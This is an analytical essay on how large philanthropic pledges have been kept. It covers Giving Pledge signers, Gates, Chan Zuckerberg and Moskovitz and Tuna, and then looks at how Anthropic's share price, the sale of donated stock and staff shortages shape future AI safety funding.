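Bill Gates, Melinda French Gates and Warren Buffett started the Giving Pledge in 2010. Its signers promise to give at least half of their wealth to charity, while living or at death. The pledge is voluntary, like the promise of Anthropic's founders, and its administrators do not track what each signer has given.

In *The Giving Pledge at 15*, a report for the Institute for Policy Studies, Collins, DeVaan and colleagues (2025) tried to track whether signers had kept the pledge. They looked at the 57 American individuals, couples and families who signed in 2010, and at all 22 American signers who had died, whatever year they signed. They divided each signer's lifetime giving by the sum of that giving and the wealth that remained, so someone who had given $1 billion and had $3 billion left would score 25%. A score of 50% counted as keeping the pledge,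 and gifts to the donor's own foundation counted as giving.

Of the 57 original signers, 32 were still alive and still billionaires. Together they scored 17.8%, and only one couple, Laura and John Arnold, had passed 50%. Applying the formula to some of the review's other figures shows how widely signers differ:

| Signers | Given by 2025 | Wealth left | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laura and John Arnold | $4.8 billion | $2.9 billion | 62% |
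| MacKenzie Scott (signed in 2019) | $19 billion | $24 billion | 44% |
| Bill Gates and Melinda French Gates | $58 billion | $136 billion | 30% |
| Warren Buffett | $55 billion | $162 billion | 25% |
| Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan | $9.8 billion | $173 billion | 5% |
| Larry Ellison | $1 billion | $162 billion | 0.6% |

The scores depend heavily on share prices. Suppose a donor gave away half of a $10 billion fortune on signing in 2010, and the other half then grew by 283%, as the 32 billionaires' combined wealth did. The donor would have $19.2 billion left and score only 21%, despite having kept the promise immediately. Someone who gave nothing for 15 years and then gave half would score 50%. Low scores among living signers are therefore weak evidence of broken promises, especially as the pledge lets them wait until death. Anthropic's founders avoid this problem because their pledge,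 as worded in October, covers a percentage of their shares, which doesn't change with the price.

The signers who have died are a better test. Eight of the 22 gave away at least half of their wealth, and the average was 43%. Collins and colleagues count another 13 who fell short, which leaves one person unaccounted for, and lawyers are still settling some of the estates. If Anthropic's founders gave away that average share, charities would receive about $64 billion of their stock at the 23 November price, instead of $118 billion.

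Donors often fell short for mundane reasons. David Rockefeller planned to leave most of his wealth to charity, but trusts for his children held the majority of his $3.3 billion estate. Microsoft's co-founder Paul Allen had given away $2 billion when he died in 2018 with $20 billion left. By the time of the review, only about $1 billion more had gone from his estate to his foundation. Chuck Feeney, who made his money in duty-free shops, was the only one of the 22 people to give away everything before he died, and it took him 22 years to give away $8 billion.

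Buffett's death on 1 December 2026 began the largest test of the pledge so far. He had donated at least $66 billion and left about $157.5 billion, so he had given away about 30% of the combined total when he died. *What will happen to Warren Buffett's fortune?* (Hanson, 2026) reports that his remaining shares must go to four family foundations by the end of 2034. If they do, he will have given away nearly everything.

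But that deadline is for transferring the shares, not for spending the money. In his 2010 letter, Buffett wanted charities to spend all of it within ten years of his estate being settled. He also used to send most of his gifts to the Gates Foundation, but his three children will now decide where the rest of the money goes. *Warren Buffett changed the giving plan for his $160 billion fortune twice* (Lichtenberg, 2026) puts the sum they will control at about $160 billion. A donor can therefore give the full amount promised while a cause that was counting on the money gets none of it.

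The scores are lenient in one way, because they count a gift to the donor's own foundation even if the foundation hasn't spent it. Collins and colleagues estimate that the original signers have given $206 billion, $164 billion of it to private foundations. But the scores may be too low, because outsiders can't see most gifts made anonymously or through donor-advised funds (DAFs) and LLCs.

The review also has no comparison group, so it can't show whether signing the pledge makes people more generous. George Soros never signed, and he has given away 76% of his wealth, according to a Forbes estimate cited by Fortune (2026). Collins himself told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that he does not want the pledge to close (*Is the Giving Pledge Living Up to Its Potential?*, 2025).

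The living original signers' foundations paid out a median of 9.2% of their assets in 2023, which supports the optimists because it is close to the 10% that Nan Ransohoff assumed for AI wealth. Her rate is therefore realistic for money already in a foundation, but much too high for money that donors have only promised. The 9.2% may also overstate what working charities receive, because some foundations give to donor-advised funds. The hedge fund manager Paul Singer's foundation sent 73% of its grants to such funds over ten years.

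### How long founders wait

David Callahan, the founder of Inside Philanthropy, told Transformer that many of the very rich give little at first because they are busy. Transformer adds that technology billionaires rarely turned to charity until long after their companies went public, and often only after they retired. The historian Benjamin Soskis thinks few technology executives have given away most of their money. Neither he nor Callahan says how many years donors typically wait before giving.

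The dates of some well-known foundations give a rough idea of when technology founders start giving. Microsoft listed in 1986. Bill Gates set up his first foundation in 1994 and the present one in 2000, the year he stepped down as chief executive. Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna launched Good Ventures in 2011, a year before Facebook listed, and the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative followed three years after the listing. Callahan thinks the Facebook founders changed what people expect of technology wealth by giving while they were still building companies. Dario Amodei's gifts to donor-advised funds before Anthropic's listing fit the newer pattern.

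Donors who start early may still give little, as Zuckerberg and Chan's score of 5% shows. Billionaires who aren't busy founders also delay giving. Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Slow Philanthropy* notes that about half of America's roughly one thousand billionaires are 70 or older, and examines why giving by the very rich lags so far behind their stated aims.

MacKenzie Scott, who received $38 billion in her divorce from Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos, is the clearest exception. She gave away $1.7 billion a little over a year after signing the pledge. By August 2026 she had given $26 billion, according to *Most billionaires are stuck in 'slow philanthropy'* (Lake, 2026). That is more than $4 billion a year since her first large round of gifts. She had no company to run, and she needs far less time and staff than a donor who designs programmes because she gives mostly to existing charities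 and lets them decide how to spend the money.

Bezos shows how a donor can lose interest in giving for reasons that sound public-spirited. He once promised to give away most of his fortune. In a 2026 interview quoted by Semafor, he argued that his companies' value to society would be "much, much larger" than the good his charity does. An AI company's founder could likewise sincerely conclude that the company's own research does more for safety than grants to outsiders.

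Callahan still expects Anthropic's founders to follow through eventually. "Leave your kid $14b?" he asked Transformer. That is a reasonable point about how much one family can use, but Ellison has had even more to give away and has so far kept over 99% of it.

### Gates and global health

The great industrialists used their fortunes to build institutions that outlived them. Andrew Carnegie's trust has made grants for more than a century, according to The New Indian Express. Cone (2026) argues in *Why Don't Philanthropists Build Anymore?* that today's billionaires prefer to fund existing organisations. Gates is at least a partial exception.

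In 2000 the Gates Foundation's pledge of $750 million helped to start Gavi, an alliance that buys vaccines for poor countries. Gavi has since helped to vaccinate more than a billion children. Governments now supply most of its money, so Gates can't take credit for all of the results. But the gift was so effective because it helped to start an institution that governments then paid to expand.

The foundation's wealth caused a different problem in research. In 2007 Arata Kochi, who led the World Health Organization's malaria programme, complained in a memo that the foundation's dominance was stifling the diversity of scientists' views. He argued that leading malaria researchers depended on the same funder, which made it hard to find independent reviewers for one another's work. The New York Times published parts of the memo in 2008. Nobody can know what those researchers would otherwise have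 studied, and malaria research had much less money before Gates arrived. Critics of AI safety's dependence on Coefficient Giving fear a similar loss of independent judgement.

In 2006 Buffett set aside $36 billion of stock, 83% of his wealth, and began giving away 5% of the remaining balance each year. He required the Gates Foundation to spend the full value of each gift it received by the following year, on top of the 5% of assets it had to spend by law. An Anthropic founder could attach the same condition to gifts of stock.

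The foundation has since lost support from two of the people who built it up. French Gates now gives mainly through her own company, Pivotal Ventures, and Buffett decided in 2024 that none of his estate would go to the Gates Foundation. The foundation avoided a crisis because it had about $75 billion of its own and Gates had promised it nearly all of his remaining fortune, then worth $107 billion. AI safety has no endowment close to that size to draw on if its major donors leave.

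Gates plans to spend everything by 2045, but the planned $9 billion to $10 billion a year may be too little to do so. If the combined $182 billion earned 5% a year, investment income would cover nearly all of that spending, and the total would hardly shrink. Spending it all in 20 years would take about $14.6 billion a year.

### Moskovitz, Tuna and AI safety

The couple's support for AI safety is the closest precedent for the coming money from frontier-lab equity. Through Coefficient Giving, they were funding the field in 2016, when few other donors took it seriously, and they are expected to give it $1 billion in 2026.

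Moskovitz and Tuna have also done better than most at keeping their pledge. By late 2025 they had put about $10 billion into their foundation and Moskovitz had about $10 billion left, which would give them a score of roughly 50%. A few months earlier, Collins and colleagues did not count them as reaching 50%, perhaps because Moskovitz was richer then or because the $10 billion in the foundation includes investment growth.

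Some of the money is still in the foundation. Pollard reports that Coefficient has directed more than $8 billion across all causes since 2014, but a March 2026 comparison by Transformer implies about $4 billion. The larger figure may include other donors' money and grants that Coefficient has approved but not yet paid.

Donors used the money to build organisations and train people. OpenAI's use of Redwood Research after the Hugging Face breach is good evidence that one determined donor can create expertise years before anyone else will pay for it.

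It is much harder to judge whether the spending made the world safer, because nobody can count AI disasters that did not happen the way Gavi can count vaccinated children. Some of the spending also helped the labs, through the couple's 2017 gift to OpenAI and training programmes whose graduates went to work for the labs. People who think these companies are the main source of danger could reasonably see part of the grantmaking as harmful.

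The couple's grants probably displaced little other money, because there was hardly any, but they may have crowded out other ideas. Transformer points out that many people at the groups that monitor Anthropic share a worldview with its employees. Coefficient concedes that it provides too large a share of the field's funding and has asked other donors to "correct our blind spots and make new bets".

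Good Ventures changed course on a small scale in 2024, when it withdrew from several areas it had funded. Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the forum LessWrong, lost one of its main funders and appealed to the public for $3 million. Small donors can replace a grant of that size but could not replace Coefficient's whole AI safety budget. Cameron Meyer Shorb of the Wild Animal Initiative told Pollard that effective altruists have learned not to rely too heavily on one funder. AI safety groups still rely too heavily on one, mostly because they have had little choice.

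### The Chan Zuckerberg Initiative

In 2015 Zuckerberg and Chan promised to give away 99% of their Facebook shares over their lifetimes. Between 2010 and 2025 they gave about $9.8 billion. Their wealth rose by $70 billion, about seven times that amount, between March and July 2025.

Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan give mainly through the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative (CZI), an LLC, so they still control the shares they put into it. Collins and colleagues estimate that CZI might hold more than $300 billion, but this is hard to believe, because the couple's entire fortune was $243 billion at the time.

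CZI's most durable work is in science. Its Biohub, which began in San Francisco in 2016, runs laboratories and builds shared tools for studying cells. CZI also paid for schools, housing and racial justice work, but later cut back much of that to concentrate on science. The Primary School, a free school that Chan co-founded for low-income families near Facebook's headquarters, announced in 2025 that it would close in 2026.

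Collins and colleagues connect the change to politics. It came as Meta dropped its own diversity programmes, and it pleased Republican leaders who had attacked the couple's earlier grants. The timing fits that explanation but doesn't prove it, because curing disease was among CZI's original aims and the couple could have concluded that their money did more good there. Either way, former grantees had to find other funders or shrink. We have little evidence about what CZI's money crowded out while it lasted, so the clearest harm came from its withdrawal.

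Both the Gates Foundation and the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative (CZI) depended on one couple at the start, but the Gates Foundation built up a large endowment that its donors could not take back, while CZI's owners kept control of their shares. Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund has the same legal form as CZI, so its beneficiaries have similarly little protection if the company's priorities change.

### How the AI donors differ

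About 2,650 Anthropic employees take part in the company's donation programme. No one of them could damage the field by leaving it, and they lose the company's matching contribution if they don't give. The record of individual billionaires is therefore a poor guide to how the employees will behave as a group. But they are less independent of each other than 2,650 unconnected donors would be, because they share an employer, a share price and often the same advisers, and a minority of early hires holds most of the pledged stock.

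The record is a much better guide to the seven founders. They are few, extremely rich and still running their company, and earlier founders in that position tended to put off giving. Zuckerberg's example also shows that a serving chief executive may have to consider how his grants affect his company's relations with the government. Amodei already faces that pressure, since allies of the Trump administration attack Anthropic and effective altruism together.

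Earlier technology fortunes are least useful as a guide to how donors fund work on their own industry. Gates's malaria grants could not hurt Microsoft, but an Anthropic shareholder's grant to a good AI evaluator could produce a report that drives customers away from Anthropic. Even Moskovitz and Tuna made most of their AI safety grants with Facebook money. Other industries that have paid for research into the harms of their own products are closer precedents for this problem than Gates or CZI.

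The AI donors also expect the world to change quickly. Feeney needed 22 years, and Gates will have taken 45 if he finishes on schedule. Donors who think they have only a decade or two should move faster, as Soskis expects, but so far there is little behaviour to support this prediction. If each of Anthropic's founders gave at Scott's pace, they would complete their $118 billion pledge in about four years. If they instead gave away 5% of the remaining shares each year, as Buffett did with the stock he set aside in 2006, they would still hold more than a third of the pledged shares after 20 years.

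## What happens to safety budgets when the share price moves

Donors have promised shares, but safety groups pay for staff and computing in dollars. A pledge's value in dollars depends on the share price on the day someone sells, and Anthropic's price has already moved a long way in its first weeks on the market.

### The first weeks of trading

TechCrunch's $156 billion estimate assumed a price of about $95, where the stock traded early on its first day. Canelakes repeated the calculation at the close on 23 November and got $144 billion. No donor had withdrawn a pledge in between. The table follows the same 1.64 billion shares, which make up the Public Benefit Fund, the employees' pledges and the match:

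| Time | Share price | Value of the same shares |
|---|---|---|
| Offer, 18 November | $83.00 | $136 billion |
| First trade, 19 November | $111.50 | $183 billion |
| Close, 19 November | $97.17 | $160 billion |
| Close, 23 November | $87.64 | $144 billion |
| Lowest close, late November | About $81 | About $133 billion |
| Close, 3 December | $121.04 | $199 billion |

Anthropic's shares first fell below their $83 IPO price on 24 November (Dina, *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time*, 2026). They then rose for six straight sessions, gaining nearly 50% from their lowest close (MarketWatch, *Anthropic is getting fast-tracked into the Nasdaq-100*, 2026). On the morning of 4 December they reached a record $124.17 and were down to $114.44 by 9:47, according to a news flash from 每日经济新闻 (*Anthropic股价盘中创上市新高后迅速转跌 跌幅扩大至5.5%*, 2026).

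The founders' pledge, which the table leaves out, was worth $112 billion at the offer and $163 billion on 3 December.

TechCrunch reported that Anthropic measures the trigger for the first addition to the Public Benefit Fund from the offer price. If so, the trigger is $124.50, which is 33 cents above the record price on 4 December. A brief spike above that level might not trigger the addition.

More large swings are likely. AAP's *Anthropic nabs Nasdaq 100 spot after wild post-IPO ride* (2026) notes that Anthropic is the first purely AI company to list its shares, so investors have little history for judging its growth and profits. Funds that track the Nasdaq 100 will have to buy the stock when it joins on 21 December, but that may not lift the price. SpaceX fell nearly 7% on the day it joined in July.

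### When the price falls

Based on the 23 November close, the central estimate was that Anthropic's employees and the match would provide $1.4 billion a year for AI safety. At the lowest close it would be $1.3 billion, and at the 3 December close $1.9 billion. The difference of about $640 million arose in less than two weeks and is more than the whole field received in 2025.

Donors don't have to change their grants every time the share price moves, but a fund that pays out a fixed percentage of its assets will eventually cut its grants by the same proportion as its assets have fallen. A fund that promises a fixed number of dollars has to sell more shares instead. A $1 million grant takes about 8,300 shares at $121.04 and about 12,300 at $81, so selling at the lower price leaves fewer shares for later grants.

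### When nobody can sell

A donor can run short of cash even if the share price never falls. Suppose an engineer has promised a safety group $10 million for January salaries and owns $50 million of Anthropic stock, but a lockup prevents the sale of almost all of it until spring. If the engineer can raise only $2 million in cash by January, the group will be $8 million short.

Very large holders will have a similar problem after the lockup ends. The founders have pledged 1.35 billion shares, more than the 1.127 billion sold in Anthropic's listing (Anthropic, 2026). Selling that many shares quickly would push down the price, so charities would raise less from a quick sale than the pledge's value at the latest close.

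### When donors lose money together

A safety group with several funders can still depend on one company's share price. Suppose a group has a budget of $6 million and gets $2 million each from an Anthropic engineer's donor-advised fund, an early investor in the company and a foundation that has kept its donated Anthropic shares. If each funder gives a fixed percentage of what its shares are worth and the price halves, all three cut their grants to $1 million and the group is left with $3 million.

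The next table assumes a 20% chance that a share price halves in a given year. It compares this group with one whose three funders hold unrelated stocks:

| Group's budget | Chance with three unrelated stocks | Chance with one stock |
|---|---|---|
| $6 million | 51% | 80% |
| $5 million | 38% | 0% |
| $4 million | 10% | 0% |
| $3 million | 1% | 20% |

The average budget is $5.4 million either way. The group with one stock is more likely to avoid a cut, but it is also 25 times as likely to lose half its income. A group can often absorb a loss of $1 million by delaying some hiring, but a loss of $3 million probably means laying people off. Other safety groups with the same funders would be looking for emergency money at the same time.

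The whole field could end up in this position. Of the roughly $2 billion a year in new safety money estimated earlier, all but $50 million depends on Anthropic's share price. If Coefficient Giving kept spending $1 billion a year, about two thirds of the combined $3 billion would depend on that price. If the share price halved, funding would fall by about $1 billion a year. Part of Coefficient's future budget may also depend on Moskovitz and Tuna's former stake in Anthropic.

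Owning shares in several AI companies gives less protection than one might hope, because the shares can fall together. On 4 December, investors learned that OpenAI's annualised revenue had stayed at about $50 billion for two months, nearly 20% below its internal target for the quarter. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026) reports that Nvidia closed down 7.8%, though it had other troubles that day. Associated Press' *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026) adds that SoftBank, an early OpenAI investor, went from a gain of 15% to a loss of 7%. Shares in Anthropic, OpenAI's main competitor, were also falling that morning, although one might expect bad news about OpenAI to help it.

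More stocks in the S&P 500 rose than fell that day, so a donor with a broad mix of shares would have done much better. AI companies' share prices don't always move together. On 23 November the Nasdaq rose about 6% while Anthropic fell 1.4%.

### Foundations that kept one stock

The David and Lucile Packard Foundation is a clear example of how a concentrated holding can put grantees' funding at risk. David Packard, co-founder of the computer company Hewlett-Packard, left the foundation $6.2 billion of the company's stock when he died in 1996. He had asked the trustees to keep the shares, and they did. By early 2003, the stock had fallen 74%, and Hewlett-Packard and its spinoff Agilent still made up 87% of the foundation's assets, according to The Daily Record's *Foundations tend to hold tightly to equities, and lose billions in slump* (2003).

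Other foundations lost money in the same crash, but how much depended on what they owned. The figures for Ford and Gates come mostly from Education Week's *A Downturn in Grants* (2002):

| Foundation | Main holdings | Assets before and after | Grant budget before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packard | 87% in two related companies | $13.1 billion (1999), $4.8 billion (end of 2002) | $616 million (2000), $200 million (2003) |
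| Ford | About three quarters in shares of many companies | $14.5 billion (2000), $9 billion (late 2002) | $901 million (2001), $560 million (2002) |
| Gates | 2% in shares, most of the rest in bonds | $21.8 billion (2000), $24.1 billion (late 2002) | $1.1 billion (2001), $671 million (2002) |

Packard lost 63% of its assets and Ford 38%, while the Gates Foundation grew by 11%, perhaps with the help of new gifts. Spreading money across many companies clearly helped Ford, but only bonds and similar assets protected a foundation when the whole market fell. The figure showing a drop in Gates's grants may be incomplete, because Education Week published it two months before Gates's financial year ended.

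The Packard Foundation laid off 60 of its 160 staff. *Cutting Its Losses* (Chronicle of Philanthropy, 2003) describes how the foundation ended a nine-year programme of more than $20 million for science teaching at Native American colleges, which few other donors wanted to support. It also cut arts grants from $15 million to $3.5 million in two years, but kept a $230 million commitment to a children's hospital named after Lucile Packard. One consultant complained that the trustees had protected the family's favourites and cut strategic work, where the money would have done more.

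Packard honoured all its existing multi-year grants, which limited the harm to the groups that held them. It paid out about $463 million in 2001 and expected to pay $406 million in 2002, based on figures in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundation Assets Sag*. For 2003 it planned to pay about $410 million, or 8.6% of its assets. Payments therefore fell by little more than a tenth from 2001 to 2003, while the budget for new grants fell by more than half, from $455 million to $200 million. Most of the loss fell on new applicants and groups whose grants were about to expire.

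Packard's finance chief, George Vera, defended the holding, saying "We had a great run", and he had a point. The foundation had only about $118 million in 1985, and even after the crash it was the seventh-wealthiest in the country, thanks to Hewlett-Packard's earlier growth and its founder's bequest. But the stock was a poor basis for promising anyone a steady income.

The fall in Meta's share price in 2022 did less damage to Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Meta's shares lost about 64% of their value that year. In July, Open Philanthropy announced that its available assets had fallen by about 40% since the end of 2021. It cut its planned 2022 funding for GiveWell's recommended charities from $500 million to $350 million, still more than the $300 million it gave in 2021.

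Open Philanthropy also raised its bar for global health grants by 10% to 20%. Previously, a grant had to do about 1,000 times as much good as giving the same money to someone earning $50,000 a year. In November, after FTX collapsed, it paused most new commitments in the part of its work that included AI safety while it reconsidered the bar for grants there.

Ether, the cryptocurrency whose price set Jaan Tallinn's minimum annual giving, also lost about two thirds of its value in 2022. Three of AI safety's most important donors had made their money in different ways, but all became poorer that year, although fraud as well as falling prices ruined FTX. By the end of 2023, Meta's shares were back above their level at the start of 2022. A group with a year or two of savings could have waited out that fall, but not the one that hit Packard.

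The Wellcome Trust, a British funder of medical research, once owned an entire drug company. It sold about a quarter of its shares in 1986, more in 1992 and most of the rest when Glaxo bought the company in 1995. It invested the proceeds broadly, and its endowment is now worth more than £35 billion. The sales took about a decade, which shows that a very large shareholder can diversify without selling all its stock at once.

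### The case for keeping AI shares

Some donors have a reason for holding on to AI stock that didn't apply to Packard's trustees. If AI advances faster than expected, the labs' shares will probably soar at the same time that safety work may be needed most. Donors who kept their shares would then have more money to give when it could do the most good.

The economist Brigitte Roth Tran called this strategy mission hedging and was the first to model it formally. *Divest, Disregard, or Double Down?* (Roth Tran 2017) considers a foundation that wants to reduce some harmful activity. The foundation chooses its investments. Then an unpredictable event determines both how bad the activity becomes and what the investments are worth. Finally, the foundation spends everything it has on reducing the harm.

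Let V be the good that one extra dollar does when the foundation spends it. If the foundation moves a little money from investment 2, such as an index fund, into investment 1, such as AI shares, the expected good changes in proportion to

E[V] × E[r₁ − r₂] + (β₁ − β₂) × Cov(V, M) + Cov(V, ε₁ − ε₂).

E is the average across possible futures, and Cov measures how much two quantities rise and fall together. The first term compares the average returns, r₁ and r₂. In the second, M is the stock market's return above that of a safe asset, and β is how strongly each investment follows the market. In the third, ε is the part of each return specific to the company. Ordinary investors diversify to get rid of company-specific risk, but a foundation should want more of it if the company does well in the futures where an extra dollar does the most good.

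The third term favours AI shares only if a dollar does more good when the problem is worse. Roth Tran's example is an advertising campaign that persuades a fixed percentage of smokers to quit. If there are twice as many smokers, the same campaign helps twice as many people. AI safety might not work like this. If AI advances so fast that new research can't affect how companies build it, an extra dollar will do little even though the need is great.

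For example, a donor might have $100 million and face two equally likely futures, one dangerous and one calm. Each $1 million does three units of good in the dangerous future and one unit in the calm one. If the donor holds AI shares, they end up worth $200 million in one future and $50 million in the other. An index fund ends up worth $125 million in both, which is the same average return as the AI shares.

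| Assumption | Average good from AI shares | Average good from the index fund |
|---|---|---|
| AI shares rise in the dangerous future | 325 | 250 |
| AI shares fall in the dangerous future | 175 | 250 |
| AI shares rise in the dangerous future, but all other donors hold them too | 200 | 219 |

The second row could describe a serious accident. If an AI system caused a disaster and governments responded by banning the most powerful models, safety researchers would have urgent work to do just as the labs lost revenue. The forum post *Does EA's funding base have the wrong correlation structure?* raises this concern about donors who are rich if AI goes smoothly and poor if it goes badly. It also gives the main counterargument, that AI shares are most likely to crash because the technology disappoints, in which case the danger would be smaller too. The sell-off on 4 December fits the counterargument,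 since investors were worried about revenue, not safety.

The third row shows a stronger objection in the case of AI safety. It assumes that the other donors' budgets double in the dangerous future and halve in the calm one, and that an extra dollar does half as much good when total spending doubles. The first donor then gets a windfall at the same time as the other donors. Roth Tran's model leaves this effect out because it has only one foundation. Since AI safety may soon get most of its money from Anthropic stock, the effect suggests that the next donor should hold something else.

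*Philanthropists Probably Shouldn’t Mission-Hedge AI Progress* applied a similar framework to AI safety. Under most of the assumptions it tested, moving more money into AI shares did less good than borrowing to invest in the portfolio with the best balance of risk and return. Hedging looked better when AI shares were very volatile and closely tracked AI progress.

Volatility also slows growth over time, because a stock that falls by half has to double to recover. Two investments can have the same average yearly return but grow at different rates. If one has typical yearly swings of 15% and the other of 30%, and the steadier one typically grows by 5% a year, the other typically grows by only about 1.6%. After 20 years, $100 would typically become about $265 in the steadier investment and $138 in the more volatile one.

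Supporters of mission hedging accept some of these limits. The forum post *A generalized strategy of mission hedging* lists AI safety as one of the strategy's two most promising uses. In the discussion of the post, a supporter concedes that donors must first find an investment that rises with the need. They must also be sure of their cause, because the strategy ties their money to it. *When to diversify* points out that the same reasoning can support spreading money out instead of concentrating it.

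Critics of hedging often object that owning shares in a company helps it do harm. Roth Tran finds little evidence that buying existing shares has this effect unless the investors are enormous. In one model she cites, ethical investors had to account for at least 20% of the investment in a polluting company before it would clean up. The shares that Anthropic and its staff have dedicated to the public good are about 18% of the company, so its donors can't assume they are too small to matter.

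### Ways to reduce the risk

Charities can sell donated shares cheaply because they pay little or no tax on the gain. They therefore lack the usual reason for keeping a stock that has risen a great deal. Suppose a fund receives shares worth $12 million and plans to make $4 million of grants a year for three years. The price changes once, six months from now:

| What the fund does | Money for grants if the price halves | If it rises by half |
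|---|---|---|
| Sells a third now and a third in each of the next two years | $8 million | $16 million |
| Sells in 12 equal monthly batches, starting now | $9 million | $15 million |
| Sells enough for two years of grants now and keeps the rest | $10 million | $14 million |
| Sells everything on receipt | $12 million | $12 million |

Selling on receipt is the only option that guarantees the planned grants, but the charity misses any later rise in the price. A charity that sold at the 23 November close would have missed a rise of 38% by 3 December. Staged sales make it less likely that a fund sells everything on a bad day, and a very large holder may have to sell this way. But the unsold shares can still lose value, so a slow schedule leaves most of the risk.

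Reserves work best when the grantee holds them. With $3 million in the bank, the group with three Anthropic-linked funders could pay its staff for a year after the price halved. Groups can also cut costs before the grants stop. Robert Greenstein's think tank on government budgets, which got 8% of its income from Packard, cut several hundred thousand dollars from its 2002 budget because it expected funding cuts, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Packard's Spending Cuts Cause Budget Woes for a Budget Expert*.

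A multi-year grant paid in advance gives a group even more security. If the fund sold everything and paid the whole $12 million at once, the group would keep the money even if the market crashed or the funder changed its mind. But the funder couldn't withdraw funding from work that turned out badly. A promise to pay in later years keeps that option open, but it is only as reliable as the funder's ability to raise the cash.

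None of these methods helps with shares still under lockup, and lockup agreements commonly forbid contracts that would guarantee a minimum price. Until spring, donors with cash have to cover any gap.

After that, a fund could sell enough shares on receipt to cover every grant it has promised, and treat only the rest as a bet on AI's progress. It should decide in advance when to sell the rest. Packard's trustees adopted a plan to sell half of their Hewlett-Packard and Agilent shares over about five years, but only in the summer of 2002, after most of the loss had occurred.

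## Whether the field can spend much more money well

If employing one person costs $300,000 a year, including office space and computing, $1 billion pays for about 3,300 people for a year. Only about 1,100 people worked full-time at AI safety organisations in 2025. How much more the field can spend before the value of each extra dollar falls sharply (its absorptive capacity) depends on how quickly it can find researchers, managers, founders, grantmakers, computing power and ideas worth funding. A group can rent more computing power within days, but training someone to run a research team takes years.

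The $300,000 figure is an assumption, but one recent grant fits it well. Coefficient Giving recommended $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which is roughly tripling its capacity. That is $22.7 million a year, enough for about 76 people at $300,000 each. Epoch had about 25 staff in 2025, so tripling would bring it to about 75.

### How many people work on AI safety

The figure of 1,100 comes from adding up the staff of more than 100 organisations in September 2025. About 600 people did technical work and 500 worked on policy, advocacy and similar things. An earlier count found about 400 people in 2022, so the field grew by roughly 40% a year. About 860 of the 1,100 worked outside the labs and government bodies, and theirs are the jobs that philanthropy mostly pays for.

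The count is rough. It included 10 people at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a university research group, but a member of the group put the number at 18. It also left out many Chinese groups. It may have been too high for a Cambridge research centre, where it included 25 people, because someone who works there thought perhaps a quarter of the work was relevant.

The count probably missed the most people at the labs, where it found only about 110. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, estimated that four labs had about 373 safety staff, or 3.4% of their employees. Philanthropy doesn't pay these people, but nonprofits have to compete with the labs to hire them.

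The growth in research papers suggests that far more people now do some safety work. *Whose Safety?* (2026) counted the AI safety papers accepted by a group of research venues and found 34 in 2020, 160 in 2023 and 1,282 in 2025. The number of papers rose eightfold in the last two of those years, while headcount would only have doubled if it had grown at its recent rate. Most of the difference must come from researchers at universities and companies who switched to safety topics or began to describe their existing work as safety research.

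If many researchers really switched to safety work, the field can recruit trained people much faster than it can train new ones. But a paper count doesn't measure quality, and the new work is narrow. *Whose Safety?* found that safety papers rely on benchmarks and the internal workings of models, and rarely use evidence from audits or deployed systems.

### Researchers and the people who supervise them

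Junior researchers are not in short supply. About 2,200 people applied to the training programme MATS for summer 2026, according to its selection analysis (MATS, 2026). A typical cohort has about 120 fellows and 100 mentors (MATS, *How many applicants made it to each stage?*), so roughly 5.5% of applicants got a place, down from 33% in summer 2022.

Low acceptance rates exaggerate the surplus of applicants, because people apply to several programmes. Suppose ten programmes have 120 places each and the same 2,200 people apply to all of them. Each programme accepts 5.5% of its applicants, but together the ten have room for 55% of them.

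Even so, AI safety fellowships expect to produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026, about twice as many people as the whole field employed a year earlier. About 80% of MATS alumni from before 2025 went on to work in AI safety. The share is probably lower for shorter or less selective programmes. The field would have to triple in a year to employ 80% of this year's graduates.

Finding people to supervise new researchers is the harder problem. Hiring managers say that because there are so few experienced researchers, they have to choose recruits who can already work without much guidance. AI tools are making this worse for beginners by doing some of the work that groups used to give them.

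A simple model shows why money can't fix this quickly. Suppose a fifth of the field's 1,100 staff can each train three newcomers a year, and a fifth of the newcomers can do the same after three years. The field would add 660 people a year for the first three years, and would take a little over four years to add the 3,300 people that an extra $1 billion a year would pay for.

Groups could grow faster by hiring managers from outside the field. A good research manager doesn't have to be an outstanding researcher, and finance or legal staff need little knowledge of AI. Senior operations jobs are harder to fill, because candidates from business often don't know the field, and people who know it are often too junior. Not having a head of operations can stop a group from hiring several researchers.

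*How much technical talent is there?* (2026) looks for engineers in a much larger pool, the about three million employees of IT consulting firms. It uses LinkedIn profiles to estimate how many of them could do machine-learning research, and tests consultancies with a several-day work trial. These engineers could help with engineering and model testing, but would help less with research where the main difficulty is deciding what to study.

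### Founders and ideas worth funding

Large grant rounds receive many more applications than they fund. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) leads the Alignment Project, whose partners include other governments, charities and AI companies. According to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the project's first round drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Reviewers shortlisted 101 and funded 60, fewer than 8% of the total. A separate AISI programme on protecting infrastructure and public systems from AI risks received over 300 applications and made 20 awards, according to *20 Systemic Safety Grant Awardees Announced*.

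Some good ideas are probably going unfunded for lack of money, but the sums are small, and academic grant rounds like the Alignment Project's can't absorb billions. The Alignment Project has £27 million in total, an average of at most £450,000 for each of its 60 projects. At that rate, funding the other 41 shortlisted proposals would cost about £18 million. Funding all 800 applications, including the ones reviewers thought weak, would cost about £360 million, roughly a quarter of what philanthropists are expected to give to AI safety in 2026.

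Coefficient has also been willing to spend more than it planned when proposals are good enough. In *A Call for AI Safety Research*, Open Philanthropy, as it was then called, expected to spend about $40 million over five months of 2025 and offered substantially more if the applications justified it. Applicants started with a 300-word expression of interest, and the funder welcomed researchers who had barely thought about safety.

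Spending much more money well requires new organisations. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Luke Muehlhauser of Coefficient listed some that are missing, including a credible scorecard for AI companies, more specialised outside auditors and better ways to monitor a model's reasoning. He thought the field needed dozens of such projects. Forty projects at $10 million a year each would cost $400 million a year.

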